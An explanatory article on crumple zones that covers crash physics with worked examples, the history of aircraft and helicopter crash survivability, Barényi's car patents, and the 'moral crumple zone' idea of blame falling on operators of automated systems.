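# Crumple zones in cars and aircraft, and the transfer of the idea to people who operate automated systems

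## How a crumple zone protects people, and the terms used for blame

A crumple zone is a part of a vehicle designed to deform in a crash so that the people inside slow down less violently. In a car, it usually takes up the front and rear ends, on either side of a stiff passenger compartment. This arrangement goes back to a 1937 idea by the engineer Béla Barényi. In the 2010s, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish extended the term from mechanics to ethics and law, applying it to people who run or monitor automated systems, such as airline pilots and the safety drivers of self-driving cars. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who is wrongly held responsible for a failure over which they had limited control.

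### Force, time and distance

A moving car has momentum, which is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and a crash into a solid wall takes that momentum away. The change in momentum equals the impulse, meaning the mean force on the car multiplied by the time for which it acts:

F × t = m × Δv

The right-hand side depends only on the mass of the car (m) and its change in velocity (Δv). A soft front end and a hard one must therefore deliver the same impulse, so the designer can reduce the force only by making the stop last longer. A stop that takes ten times as long needs a tenth of the force. *Crash Science in the Classroom* (Jones, 2022), a teaching guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, illustrates this with eggs. An egg that hits a wall breaks, but one that hits a bed sheet survives the same loss of momentum because the sheet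 takes longer to stop it.

Designers do not choose a stopping time directly, however. They choose how much structure can fold up and how hard it resists, so a second equation is more use to them. The car's energy of motion is ½mv², and the front end has to absorb it by doing work, which is force multiplied by distance:

F × d = ½ × m × v²

Against a rigid wall, d is the depth by which the front end crushes. Since force is also mass times acceleration, the mass cancels and leaves the mean deceleration:

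a = v² / 2d

A car that slows evenly covers the distance at half its initial speed on average, so the stop takes a time of 2d/v.

A 1,500 kg car that hits a rigid wall at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy at impact. Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, uses the same speed in its full-width frontal test. The table compares a front end that crushes by 0.6 m with one that crushes by only 0.1 m. Deceleration is in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and the last column gives the force on a 75 kg person who slows at the same rate as the car.

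| Crush depth | Stopping time | Mean deceleration | Mean force on the car | Mean force on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | about 0.09 s | about 16 g | about 240 kN | about 12 kN |
| 0.1 m | about 0.014 s | about 98 g | about 1,450 kN | about 72 kN |

Half a metre of folding metal reduces the force on the person to a sixth. Even this reduced force is briefly greater than the weight of a tonne.

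A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, which limits how well crushing can protect the people inside. At 100 km/h the same car has four times the energy it has at 50 km/h, and it would need 2.4 m of crush to hold the deceleration at 16 g. Few cars have that much crushable length in front of the driver's feet.

The metal also has to stay bent. *Crumple zones* (Physics Today, 2011) describes Barényi's end sections as meant to absorb energy by deforming plastically, which means permanently. A front end that behaved like a perfect spring would store the 145 kilojoules and then return them, throwing the car backwards at 50 km/h and doubling the change in momentum. Steel that stays bent absorbs most of the energy, largely as heat.

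Real crashes don't follow the formula exactly. Shultz (2025), in *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test*, reports on a Nissan Murano that engineers in Ohio ran into a rigid barrier in April 2025 for the US government's crash-rating programme. The car weighed 2,144 kg with its dummies and instruments and was travelling at 56.66 km/h. The maximum crush, measured afterwards, was 447 mm. This gives a mean deceleration of about 28 g, probably a slight overestimate, because crushed metal springs back a little before anyone can measure it. The driver dummy's chest reached 40.9 g, excluding spikes shorter than three milliseconds, against a threshold of 60 g. The chest figure is higher than the car's mean, as expected, because the front end's resistance rises and falls as different parts fold, and because the dummy starts to slow only once the belt has taken up its slack, so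 it has less time to stop than the car has.

For a given speed and crush depth, peak deceleration is lowest when the force stays constant throughout the crush. Engineers can approach this ideal but not reach it, so the 16 g in the worked example is best read as a minimum.

### Why crushing is not enough

Jones gives a three-part rule for keeping people safe in crashes: extend the impact time, keep the occupant compartment intact, and tie the occupants to the compartment. Aircraft designers work from much the same list. A NATO text on protecting people in air crashes describes a container around the occupant, a seat and restraint to hold the occupant there, and limits on how hard the container decelerates. A crumple zone only extends the impact time. The other two parts need separate structures, and if either fails, the crumple zone may give the occupants little protection.

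The passenger compartment, or safety cell, is a stiff box that must keep its shape while the crumple zone deforms. Without a crumple zone, according to Physics Today, a high-speed impact can buckle the whole frame, including the compartment, and push the engine in among the passengers. The same could happen with a crumple zone in front of a weak compartment, because the crushing would continue past the dashboard. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) measures intrusion, the loss of survival space inside the compartment, separately from the crash pulse, the record of how sharply and for how long the compartment decelerates. A car can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A rigid steel block, for example, would have no intrusion but a very severe crash pulse.

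Some crashes miss the crumple zone. In a small-overlap crash, only the outer edge of the front end strikes the obstacle, and the forces go straight into the wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between the engine and the cabin). The safety cell then has to resist forces that no crushing has reduced, as IIHS's *About our tests* explains, and the wheel may end up in the footwell. An older NHTSA review examined 122 fatal frontal crashes, from a national sample running to 2007, in which a belted front-seat occupant of a fairly new car had died. A substantial share were too severe for any car of the time. Among the rest, the main reason for the deaths was poor structural engagement, meaning that the parts of the car that should have absorbed the energy had not properly met whatever the car hit.

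A crumple zone can also be fully crushed before the car stops. Suppose the front end in the worked example resists with a steady 240 kN, can crush by exactly 0.6 m, and hits the wall at 70 km/h instead of 50. The crumple zone absorbs 145 kJ of the car's roughly 284 kJ, leaving the car moving at 49 km/h. If the structure behind it yields by another 0.1 m, the mean deceleration over that distance is about 94 g. The occupants go through a moderate deceleration followed by one nearly as bad as hitting the wall at 50 km/h with no crumple zone. A stiffer front end would raise the speed at which this happens, but it would also decelerate the occupants more sharply in milder crashes, which are far more common. Designers have to choose a speed to design for, and protection falls quickly above it.

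When a car begins to slow, an occupant without a belt carries on at the original speed until they hit something inside it. Safety researchers call this the second collision; the first is the car hitting the wall. Before the Murano's test, the driver dummy's chest was 305 mm from the hub of the steering wheel and its head was 804 mm from the windscreen. In the 50 km/h example, with the full 0.6 m of crush and no airbag, the chest of an unbelted driver sitting at those distances would reach the hub after about 0.06 seconds. By then the car would have lost most of its speed and the driver none, so they would meet at about 36 km/h. A head that travelled freely to the windscreen would arrive after the car had stopped and hit the glass at the full 50 km/h, so the crumple zone would not have reduced its impact speed. If head and glass gave way by 5 cm between them, the mean deceleration would be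 nearly 200 g. The Montana Department of Transportation points out that in the second collision an unrestrained person has only the body to absorb the energy.

A seat belt changes this by making the person slow down with the car, so the 0.6 m of crush becomes part of the person's stopping distance. Modern front belts also have tensioners, which pull the webbing tight at the start of the crash, and force limiters, which let some of it out again before the load on the chest gets too high. If the belt and airbag let the body move forward 0.2 m inside the cabin while the car crushes by 0.6 m, the body has 0.8 m to stop, and the ideal mean deceleration falls from 16 g to about 12 g. The rear seats of most cars lack these devices, according to IIHS's *Rear-seat occupant protection hasn't kept pace with the front*, so front and rear occupants can get quite different protection from the same crumple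 zone.

Posture may matter too. Stanciuc-Otat, Scholz and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Sensor Experimental Framework for Assessing Occupant and Vehicle Dynamics*, crashed a 1,480 kg car into a rigid barrier at 55.9 km/h with two belted dummies leaning forward, as people might after automatic emergency braking. The highest chest deceleration was about 62 g, and the load at one point on a belt reached 9.8 kN. The difference between this 62 g and the Murano's 41 g can't be attributed to posture, because the cars were different, the 62 g is a momentary peak, and the researchers ran the test only once, with no upright dummies for comparison.

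Even a well-restrained body undergoes a third collision, in which the internal organs keep moving until they hit the walls of the body cavities. Nothing in the car can prevent this, but a crumple zone makes it less severe by slowing the whole body more gently, which is the reason for having one.

### Operators and responsibility

Elish applied the phrase to failures that are more complex than a car hitting a wall. They happen in socio-technical systems, in which machines, people, organisations and rules together produce an outcome. An airliner in flight is one example. Its safety depends on the airframe, the autopilot software, the crew, the airline that trained them and the authority that certified the aircraft.

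The operator is the person who runs or monitors an automated system at the moment it acts, such as a pilot, a safety driver or a clinician. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its actions, monitors it, or can override it. The phrase covers very different amounts of control. Someone who must approve each action can stop the system by doing nothing, while someone who only monitors it has to notice a problem, work out what it is, and act before the harm is done.

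"Responsible" is equally ambiguous, and people arguing about operators easily switch between its senses. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise for it, and legally responsible if they must answer for it in law.

Car hire can illustrate all three. A customer who drives a hired car into a wall while reading a text message causes the damage, deserves blame for it and will have to pay. If the car instead slides on ice that no careful driver would have noticed, the customer still causes the damage, in the sense of being at the wheel, but it would be unfair to blame them. They may still have to pay, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* notes, a hire contract can make the customer liable for part of the repairs even when the accident was not their fault. If another driver dents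 the car while it is parked overnight, the customer does not cause the dent and is not to blame for it, but may still have to pay.

Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Aristotle tied blame to control, holding that people are not to blame for what they had no effective power to choose. Blame also depends on knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it.

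Some philosophers go further and argue that outcomes make no difference to how blameworthy a person is. On this view, if two drivers read their messages at the wheel, and one hits a wall while the other gets home by luck, they are equally blameworthy. The usual arguments are that neither driver controlled the outcome, or that it is unfair to treat equal carelessness unequally. Talbert (2024) argues instead that outcomes, and the causal links that lead to them, are the wrong kind of thing to make a person blameworthy.

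The law does not follow them. It punishes murder and attempted murder differently, even when the intention is the same. In some areas it also applies strict liability, which holds people accountable for certain harms even if they could not have prevented them. A reasonable argument for strict liability is that everything people do puts others at some risk, and someone has to bear the loss when harm occurs. Making the person who caused the harm pay for it need not imply that they did wrong.

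Operators are in a harder position than the hire-car customer because their job gives them duties in advance. Because a captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, people hold the captain responsible for a shipwreck. This inference is usually sound, but it assumes that the person could carry out those duties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, it is not appropriate to hold a person fully responsible for failing in duties that were unrealistic or over-demanding. Whether this applies to someone who monitors a machine depends on what they could see and what they could still do about it in the time they had.

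## Making aircraft crashes survivable, 1917 to 2026

In 1917 most people in aviation believed that only luck let anyone survive an air crash. Hugh De Haven, an American cadet in the Canadian branch of the Royal Flying Corps, came to doubt this after he was the only survivor of a mid-air collision between two Curtiss Jenny trainers that year. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, writes that De Haven spent six months recovering and was then assigned to collect the bodies of other casualties, where he kept seeing injuries that engineers could have prevented if they had known more about crashes.

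The crash broke both of De Haven's legs and ruptured his liver, pancreas and gallbladder. According to Lewis (2001), a Royal Air Force doctor, De Haven blamed some of these injuries on his safety belt, which had a narrow, pointed buckle in the middle.

The armed services were more interested in why aircraft came down. After the First World War, an analysis of military losses attributed over 90% of fatal crashes to "failure of the flyer himself", and the services began to select, train and medically monitor their pilots more carefully. These measures were sensible, but a pilot's mistake could explain only why an aircraft hit the ground. De Haven wanted to know why the pilot then died in a cockpit that was still intact.

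Medical officers noticed early on that pilots were dying when their heads hit the cowl, and cutting it away to leave eight inches (20 cm) of clearance almost eliminated these injuries. A Royal Navy medical report of 1915 wrongly advised pilots to undo their belts before landing, though its author had abandoned this view by the following year. In 1936 US Army investigators examined a crash that had killed both occupants. Both cockpits were intact, but there was blood on the damaged centre of each instrument panel. The Army then tested restraints on volunteers, who jack-knifed forward and tolerated only 8 g in a lap belt alone, but tolerated 15 g when shoulder straps were added.

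### Eight falls and the 200 g figure

De Haven lost interest in crash protection after the war, but a car accident in 1935 revived it. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied the head injuries of people who had fallen, and collected newspaper reports of people who survived falls from great heights. In 1942 the journal *War Medicine* published his analysis of eight falls of 50 to 150 feet (15 to 46 m).

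Falls suited the purpose because anyone can estimate both the speed and the stopping distance afterwards. The height gives the speed at impact, and the depth of the dent in the ground, or in whatever the person landed on, gives the distance. If air resistance is small, v² = 2gh, and the formula for mean deceleration reduces to:

a / g = h / d

The mean deceleration in g equals the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. Someone who falls 15 m and stops in 15 cm undergoes about 100 g.

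Ralph Nader's *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* describes a case that De Haven investigated, in which a man fell 175 feet (53 m) from a smokestack onto a pile of loose rubble, spent a day in hospital and went back to work. De Haven estimated the force at just under 25,000 pounds (about 111 kN). For a man of 75 kg, that is about 150 times body weight, so the rubble and the body together must have given way by about 35 cm, or slightly less if air resistance slowed the fall. Loose rubble could plausibly shift that far. The fall was higher than the range covered in the 1942 paper, so it may not be one of the eight.

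De Haven also worked out that hitting a surface at 50 mph would put less force on the head than slipping on ice, provided the surface bent or dented by five or six inches. The arithmetic supports this. In an ordinary fall, the head may hit the ground at about 15 mph. At 50 mph it has eleven times the energy, so it needs eleven times the stopping distance to keep the force the same. A skull hitting ice stops in less than half an inch, so five and a half inches is more than eleven times that distance.

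The 1942 paper concluded that the body can tolerate about 200 g for brief intervals, provided the force acts across the body's long axis, as it does when someone lands flat on their back. A person who falls 50 feet and decelerates at 200 g stops in about nine thousandths of a second. The 200 g figure is an average calculated from the depth of a dent, so an error of a fifth in that depth changes the result by about a fifth.

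The larger problem is that all eight people had lived, so their cases show that a person can survive such forces but don't show how many people do. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, a case report about a rock climber, cites a study of 287 people injured in falls, in which everyone who fell from about eight storeys (90 to 100 feet) or higher died. That height is well within De Haven's range. Snyder's *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall* (1963) covered many more people, 137 who fell up to 275 feet, but they were all survivors too. A later project, *Study of Impact Tolerance Through Free-Fall Investigations*, started from 2,100 falls, investigated 110 on site and simulated twelve on a computer.

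For De Haven's purpose, though, a few survivors were nearly enough. There would have been little point in redesigning cockpits if the body could bear only slightly more than everyday forces, and the falls showed that it could bear much more. They did not give designers a safe limit, and the 200 g figure did not help with forces along the spine, which turned out to be the main difficulty in helicopters.

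### Packing people like freight

The falls paper brought De Haven to the attention of medical researchers, and in March 1942 Cornell University's medical college in New York set up a Crash Injury Research project under his direction. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated American air accidents, agreed to supply data. As late as 1941, according to Ramsey, New York's Chief Medical Examiner had objected that no two humans were alike, so nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another. The Cornell group answered this objection in practice by giving investigators a standard form for recording each crash, which let the researchers count what recurred.

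By the end of the Second World War De Haven had analysed 185 aircraft accidents. According to Lewis, De Haven concluded that people often survived without serious injury even when the crash had partly collapsed the cabin. He also concluded that when the cabin distorted but held together, heavy instruments, solid panels, control wheels and weak seat backs caused most of the serious injuries and deaths. Failed belts and belt anchorages made severe injuries to the head, chest and limbs more likely. De Haven thought previous estimates of human tolerance had been far too low. His evidence for this was better than in the falls study, because the Cornell data included deaths as well as survivals. At first only a few manufacturers said they would change their designs.

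*Accident Survival* (De Haven, 1952) addressed automotive engineers about both aeroplanes and passenger cars. Its packaging principles compare the two to a shipping crate. A good crate does not burst open and spill its contents, or collapse onto them. Its outer layers yield under a blow and spread the force before it reaches the inner container, so they must not be brittle. Packing material holds the goods still and presses on their strongest parts. In a vehicle, the inner container is the cabin, the yielding outer layer is the nose or belly, and the packing is the seat and harness. The seat and harness should load the pelvis and ribcage and not the soft abdomen, which the belt buckle of 1917 had loaded.

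The comparison made it easier to move the research from aircraft to cars, because the same principles and methods of recording injuries applied to both. De Haven's interest turned to cars in the early 1950s. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, he wanted aviation research to have its own programme as public attention shifted to the roads. That programme left Cornell in 1957 for the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit he had helped to found in 1945. Nader and other campaigners later took much of their evidence against the car industry from the car studies.

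### From crop-sprayers to Army helicopters

Agricultural aircraft were among the first to use the Cornell findings. Their pilots fly a few metres above the ground among trees and wires, so they hit things more often than most pilots, but at fairly low speeds. Fred Weick, an American designer who drew on De Haven's advice, gave Piper's Pawnee of the late 1950s a high cockpit with the engine and the chemical hopper in front of it. In a nose-first crash, the structure ahead of the pilot collapses progressively. This was closer to a car's crumple zone than the design of any other aircraft of the period.

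The US Army studied the subject more systematically. In 1960 its transport research command began paying the Flight Safety Foundation's crash researchers to study how forces, structural failures, fires and injuries were related in aircraft accidents. The researchers collected their results into a guide for designers in 1967, and the third edition, in 1971, became the basis of a military standard for light aircraft and helicopters. The fifth edition, the U.S. Army's *Aircraft Crash Survival Design Guide* (1989), has five volumes and includes checklists on which a designer has to explain every "no" answer.

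The guide groups the influences on survival under five headings, which accident investigators remember by the acronym CREEP: container, restraint, energy absorption, environment and postcrash factors. The first three correspond to the three-part rule for cars, except that restraints must also hold cargo and equipment, because loose objects can hit people in a crash. Environment covers whatever a flailing head or arm could reach, such as a weapon sight or a control column, which designers must move, pad or allow to give way. Postcrash factors are the fire, smoke or water that people must escape after surviving the impact.

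Investigators still use the scheme, which is the subject of Knott's (2020) master's thesis, *Redefining Creep*. Its last heading has no close counterpart in De Haven's crate, but the Army made some of its quickest progress in that area. Crash-resistant fuel systems have tough tanks, frangible attachments (designed to break under load) and valves that seal themselves when a pipe pulls apart, so the tank can shift in a crash without spilling fuel. The Army fitted them to all its existing helicopters, and deaths from burns in otherwise survivable crashes became rare.

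The first large Army fleets designed from the start to meet these crash requirements were the Black Hawk transport helicopter and the Apache attack helicopter, which entered service in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Retrofitting can add a better seat or fuel tank to an older helicopter, but it can't easily add depth under the floor.

### How a helicopter shares out a vertical impact

Helicopters often come down hard and fairly flat, which is the worst direction of impact for someone sitting upright because the force runs up the spine. With proper restraint, people can withstand nearly all survivable crash forces from the front or side without extra energy absorption, but severe vertical impacts require it. British researchers who tested early ejection seats on volunteers set a limit of 25 g at any point in the ejection. Even so, Lewis notes that up to 70% of Royal Air Force crew who ejected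 in the powerful cartridge-fired seats of the 1950s had compression fractures of the spine.

Army helicopter seats therefore aim to hold the occupant to about 14 to 15 g. The design case for the whole aircraft is a vertical impact at 12.8 m/s (42 feet per second), the speed of an object that has fallen 8.4 m. Stopping from that speed at a steady 14.5 g requires

d = 12.8² / (2 × 14.5 × 9.81) ≈ 0.58 m

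Gravity keeps pulling during the stop, which adds about 4 cm to the stopping distance. No single part of a helicopter can conveniently provide that much travel, so the landing gear, the structure under the floor and the seat each provide some of it. The landing gear's legs compress like very stiff shock absorbers. The underfloor beams then crumple, and the seat slides down its supports against a device that resists with a nearly constant force, for example by bending a metal strip.

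The example below follows a 12.8 m/s impact and assumes that every part resists with a steady force. It also assumes that the landing gear alone can stop a descent at 6.1 m/s (20 feet per second) over 0.40 m, that the underfloor structure can crush by 0.145 m, and that the seat can stroke by 0.30 m. The Army standard requires the gear to stop a 6.1 m/s descent onto level, hard ground without the belly touching.

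| Stage | Speed at the start | Distance the occupant travels | Mean deceleration of the floor | Mean deceleration of the occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing gear strokes | 12.8 m/s | 0.40 m | about 5 g | about 5 g |
| Underfloor structure crushes and seat strokes | 11.3 m/s | 0.445 m | about 44 g | 14.5 g |

The landing gear absorbs less than a quarter of the energy and removes only 1.5 m/s of speed. The floor then stops very abruptly, while the seat gives the occupant three times as long to stop. The total stopping distance is more than 0.58 m because the gear slows the aircraft at well below the 14.5 g limit.

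A seat with a fixed resisting force suits only one weight of person. A seat that holds an 80 kg occupant to 14.5 g will decelerate a 60 kg occupant at about 19 g. A 100 kg occupant will decelerate at 11.6 g but need a quarter more stroke. Some seats can be adjusted for the occupant's weight.

The sequence also depends on the ground. On marsh, on water or among rocks, the wheels may not meet enough resistance to compress the landing gear. In the example above, if the gear absorbed no energy, the occupant would reach the end of the seat's travel still moving at 6.1 m/s. If the body then stopped within another 5 cm, its mean deceleration would be about 38 g. Skids have more area than wheels and may do better in mud. Soft soil can absorb some energy in a purely vertical impact, but if the helicopter is also moving forward, its nose may dig in and stop it abruptly.

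For this reason the U.S. Army sets requirements at two levels. The complete aircraft must meet the design impact, and the seats, restraints and landing gear must each meet their own minimum in case another part fails. Requirements for the whole aircraft alone would give designers more freedom to find an efficient combination of these parts. But according to the guide, the available analysis was not reliable enough for this, and designers cannot crash-test complete aircraft early enough in a programme to check every idea. Retractable landing gear makes the underfloor structure even more important, because the aircraft may hit the ground before the wheels are down.

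Some occupants of the newer helicopters have survived vertical impacts near 15.2 m/s (50 feet per second), which involve about 40% more energy than the 12.8 m/s design case. Investigators have to estimate these speeds from the wreckage, and soft ground or a favourable angle may have helped. Like De Haven's falls, these cases are good evidence that people can survive impacts above the design speed, but they are of little use for estimating how likely survival is.

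### Why an aircraft can't have a car's front end

An airliner touches down at several times the speed of a car in a crash test. In 1984 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, deliberately crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 at 75.6 m/s forwards and 5.2 m/s downwards. To stop from that forward speed at a mean of 16 g, as in the car example, the aircraft would need about 18 m of crushable nose. The structure would be heavy and in the pilots' way, and the airline would have to carry it on every flight for an event that almost never happens.

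Aircraft can often lose their forward speed by sliding, if there is nothing solid in the way. Decelerating at a steady half a g, the Boeing would take nearly 600 m to stop, and its occupants would hardly strain against their belts. Designers can then concentrate on the vertical speed, which is much lower, and on keeping the fuselage from digging in or breaking open.

There is little room below the occupants either. In a small aircraft or helicopter they sit close to the belly, and designers would like to use the space under the floor for fuel and cables. A helicopter also carries its gearbox and rotor, and often its engines, above the cabin, so a structure that yields too easily lets them fall on the occupants. These heavy parts must stay up or break away clear of the cabin, whereas a car's designer can usually put the engine ahead of the occupants and arrange for it to slide under them.

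### Crashing aircraft on purpose

Light aircraft lagged behind cars for a long time. Around 1970 their death rate per passenger-mile in the United States was at least seven times that of cars, though the rate depends on how often aircraft crash as well as how well they protect people. In 1974 NASA, the FAA and the industry began a programme of full-scale crash tests at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia. *A History of Full-Scale Aircraft and Rotorcraft Crash Testing and Simulation*, by Jackson, Boitnott and colleagues, records 33 tests of light aircraft in the programme's first ten years. Most of the aircraft cost only their scrap value, because a flood at the Piper factory had made them unsellable.

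The tests used a 73 m steel gantry that NASA had built to train Apollo astronauts for the last stretch of a Moon landing. Engineers hung the aircraft on cables, pulled it back and let it swing. Small explosive charges cut the cables just before impact, so the aircraft hit the ground in free flight at a speed and angle the engineers had chosen. For faster crashes, they strapped rockets to the wings. Sensors measured accelerations in the structure and in the dummies, and the results helped to set the impact conditions that the FAA still uses to certify aircraft seats.

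Aluminium tends to fold when it crushes, absorbing energy as it bends. Carbon-fibre composites are light and strong but often brittle, so a composite floor beam may snap after absorbing very little energy. In 1994 the Langley engineers crashed a Lear Fan 2100, a mostly carbon-fibre business aircraft, at 25 m/s forwards and 9.4 m/s downwards. Accelerations at floor level were much higher than in comparable metal aircraft. In 1999 they crashed a second Lear Fan at the same speeds after fitting an energy-absorbing composite structure under its floor. The first aircraft had forward-facing seats and the second had side-facing ones, so differences in the dummy readings may not be due to the new structure alone.

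Army research suggests that the trouble lay in the design rather than in composites themselves. In 1987 Bell and Sikorsky each supplied a helicopter airframe made mainly of composites for a crash test at Langley. Bell's hit the ground at a vertical speed of 12.8 m/s, the Army's full design speed, and a forward speed of 8.2 m/s. Sikorsky's hit at 11.9 m/s vertically. Jackson, Boitnott and colleagues report in *A Summary of DOD-Sponsored Research Performed at NASA Langley's Impact Dynamics Research* that the airframes saved weight and performed better in a crash. Unlike the Lear Fan programme, the helicopter programme had included crash requirements from the beginning.

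Engineers also used the gantry to study how the ground surface affects a crash. In 1996 and 1997 they crashed four Cirrus light aircraft at the same speed and angle, two onto concrete and two onto soft soil. They had modified the aircraft so that the nose would skid over soil instead of ploughing into it, and the changes worked. In 2001 a modified Lancair light aircraft combined such features with a crushable floor, load-limiting seats and better restraints, and hit the ground at 29 m/s. The cabin kept its shape and the loads on the dummies stayed within survivable limits. The impact was harder than the rules for aircraft seats required, but this was only a single test.

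The FAA wanted to use the Boeing 720 test to demonstrate a fuel additive that was supposed to prevent a large fireball. The aircraft hit the lake bed yawed and with its left wing low. A steel obstacle intended to tear open the wings cut into an engine, which ignited the fuel and caused a large fire. NASA still recovered data from 97% of about 350 sensors, the first such measurements from a jet airliner in a free-flight crash.

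### Airliner seats and composite fuselages

In a crash, airliner passengers depend heavily on their seats staying attached to the floor. Since 1988 the FAA has required seats in newly designed airliners to pass dynamic tests as well as the older static ones. One test simulates a forward impact, with a peak deceleration of at least 16 g and a speed change of at least 13.4 m/s, about the same as a car hitting a wall at 50 km/h. Another is mainly vertical, with a peak of at least 14 g and a speed change of at least 10.7 m/s, and the compressive force on the dummy's lower spine must not exceed 6.7 kN. The FAA later extended the requirement to airliners of older designs built from October 2009.

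Flight Safety Foundation's *European Report Recommends Smoke Hoods for Passengers* (1998) summarises a report by the European Transport Safety Council, which gave priority to stronger connections between seats and floor, stronger overhead lockers and three-point harnesses for passengers. Most economy passengers still have only a lap belt. The volunteers of 1936 tolerated barely half as much deceleration in a lap belt as with shoulder straps. However, they had no seat in front to brace against, and they were reporting what they could stand, which is well below what would injure them.

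The Boeing 787, the first large airliner with a fuselage made mainly of carbon fibre, brought the Lear Fan's problem to large airliners. The FAA had based its crash rules on the assumption that a fuselage would behave more or less like aluminium, so in 2007 it imposed special conditions on the 787. Boeing had to show that the occupants' chances in a survivable impact would be about as good as in a metal airliner of similar size, with tolerable accelerations, enough living space, secure lockers and usable exits. The conditions did not require the 787 to improve on the metal aircraft.

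### Crushable runways and breakable masts

An aircraft has no room for a long crumple zone, but an airport can provide extra stopping distance on the ground. Where a runway ends near a road or a river, some airports install an engineered materials arresting system, which is a bed of lightweight, crushable material, such as foamed concrete or foamed glass, just past the end of the runway. If an aircraft overruns the runway, its wheels break through the surface of the bed and sink in, and crushing the material uses up the aircraft's energy. The first bed was installed at New York's Kennedy airport in 1996, and such beds have since stopped more than twenty aircraft in the United States.

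An arrestor bed is usually designed to stop an airliner that leaves the runway at 70 knots (36 m/s). If it does this in 120 m, the mean deceleration is only about 0.55 g. The bed crushes instead of the aircraft, and because it can be far longer than an aircraft's nose, the people on board need much less protection. It helps little if the aircraft enters much too fast or passes to one side. It also relies on the wheels sinking in, so it may not work as intended for an aircraft sliding on its belly.

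International standards require equipment that has to stand in an aircraft's path, such as approach lights and the antennas that guide landings, to be frangible. A frangible mast should break at a low load and fall clear, so the aircraft can carry on and slow down somewhere safer. It protects people in nearly the opposite way to a crumple zone, because it should absorb as little energy as possible. The foundations matter as much as the mast, as became clear in December 2024 when Jeju Air Flight 2216 overran a runway in South Korea and struck the concrete-reinforced embankment supporting an antenna.

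### Electric air taxis

Several companies are developing small electric aircraft that take off vertically on multiple rotors, mostly as air taxis. These aircraft combine many of the difficulties above. Most have composite structures, the cabin floor is close to the ground, and many carry heavy batteries, rotors or a wing above the passengers.

NASA closed the Langley gantry in 2003 and planned to demolish it, but kept it and has used it to study air taxis. In 2022 its engineers dropped a full-scale mock-up of a cabin. The crushable floor and the stroking seats largely worked as intended. The roof, which carried a weight representing the wing, rotors and battery, then collapsed into the cabin. The computer models had not predicted this collapse. The engineers dropped a second cabin in June 2025, again with dummies aboard, to gather data for better models and for future certification rules.

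Batteries also change the fire risk after a crash, because a damaged lithium battery can catch fire some time after the impact without a leak or outside spark, whereas a fuel tank is safe if it doesn't leak. European certification guidance includes a test in which the manufacturer drops the battery from 15.2 m, the height regulators already use for helicopter fuel tanks. The battery hits the ground at about 17 m/s, faster than the 12.8 m/s for which the Army designs its seats, so it may have to withstand a worse impact than the passengers could.

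## The crumple zone in cars, 1937 to 2026

Before the Second World War, carmakers demonstrated safety by showing how strong their cars were. *Safety 1*, a German history of the subject, mentions a photograph of workers standing on top of a DKW, a make whose partly plywood bodies customers doubted. Ford and Volkswagen let cars roll over the edge of a pit. These stunts were useful tests, since a roof that keeps its shape protects people in a rollover. They also fit the conventional wisdom of the time. *The father of car safety* (Prosser, 2021) describes this as the belief that a car should be equally rigid from bumper to bumper and keep its basic form in an accident.

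Few cars were that rigid. William Harper, a California physicist who investigated 209 collisions after the war, used a typical head-on crash as an example in *Prevention and Reduction of Injuries in Traffic Collisions* (1953). The car hits a solid object at 30 mph (48 km/h) and crushes by two feet (0.61 m), which gives a mean deceleration of 15 g. Harper evidently thought two feet of crush unremarkable. Ordinary cars already crumpled, but nobody had decided where they should crumple or made sure that the crushing would stop at the cabin.

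### Barényi's patents

In 1937, Béla Barényi came up with the idea of a car with a rigid middle section and deformable ends. Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, hired him two years later. Sources disagree about whether he patented the idea at the time. AutoSpeed's *The crumple zone man*, a text supplied by Mercedes, says he filed for a patent in January 1937 on a "motor vehicle with body divided into three sections". Physics Today mentions only an idea, and TÜV Nord's *A brief history of vehicle safety* (2025) dates even the idea to 1950. He probably did apply in 1937, but AutoSpeed gives no patent number to show that a patent was granted, so it is safer to call 1937 the date of the idea.

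At Daimler-Benz, Barényi first worked on the floor structure of cars. His platform frame, which he patented in 1941, replaced a frame of crossed oval tubes under the Mercedes 170 V Cabriolet. The new frame vibrated less and gave better protection in a side impact. In 1945 and 1946 he designed two cars that never went into production, the Terracruiser and the Concadoro. Each had a strong passenger cell with deformable cells flexibly attached at the ends.

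The Terracruiser's flexible mounting was meant to absorb vibrations as well as to protect people in a collision, according to The Auto Channel's *Patent No. DBP 854 157* (2009), which reproduces a company text. Barényi's Spanish patent, *Mejoras en la construccion de vehiculos automoviles con chasis*, covers a car of the same "cell system". Its main claim is for an end section that carries an axle and is hinged to the middle section, with springs between them. The crumple zone was therefore one use of a more general scheme for dividing a car into cells.

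Daimler-Benz filed the famous crumple zone patent, German number 854157, on 23 January 1951 under the title "Motor vehicle, in particular for the transport of persons". *Knautschzone* (2021), a summary by the German patent office (Deutsches Patent- und Markenamt), compares the patent's two main drawings. The first represents existing cars, which were about equally strong along their whole length but much weaker towards the sides. The second shows a car divided into cells of different strength. The passenger cell is the strongest and gets stronger towards its sides, while the front and rear cells are weaker and give way first.

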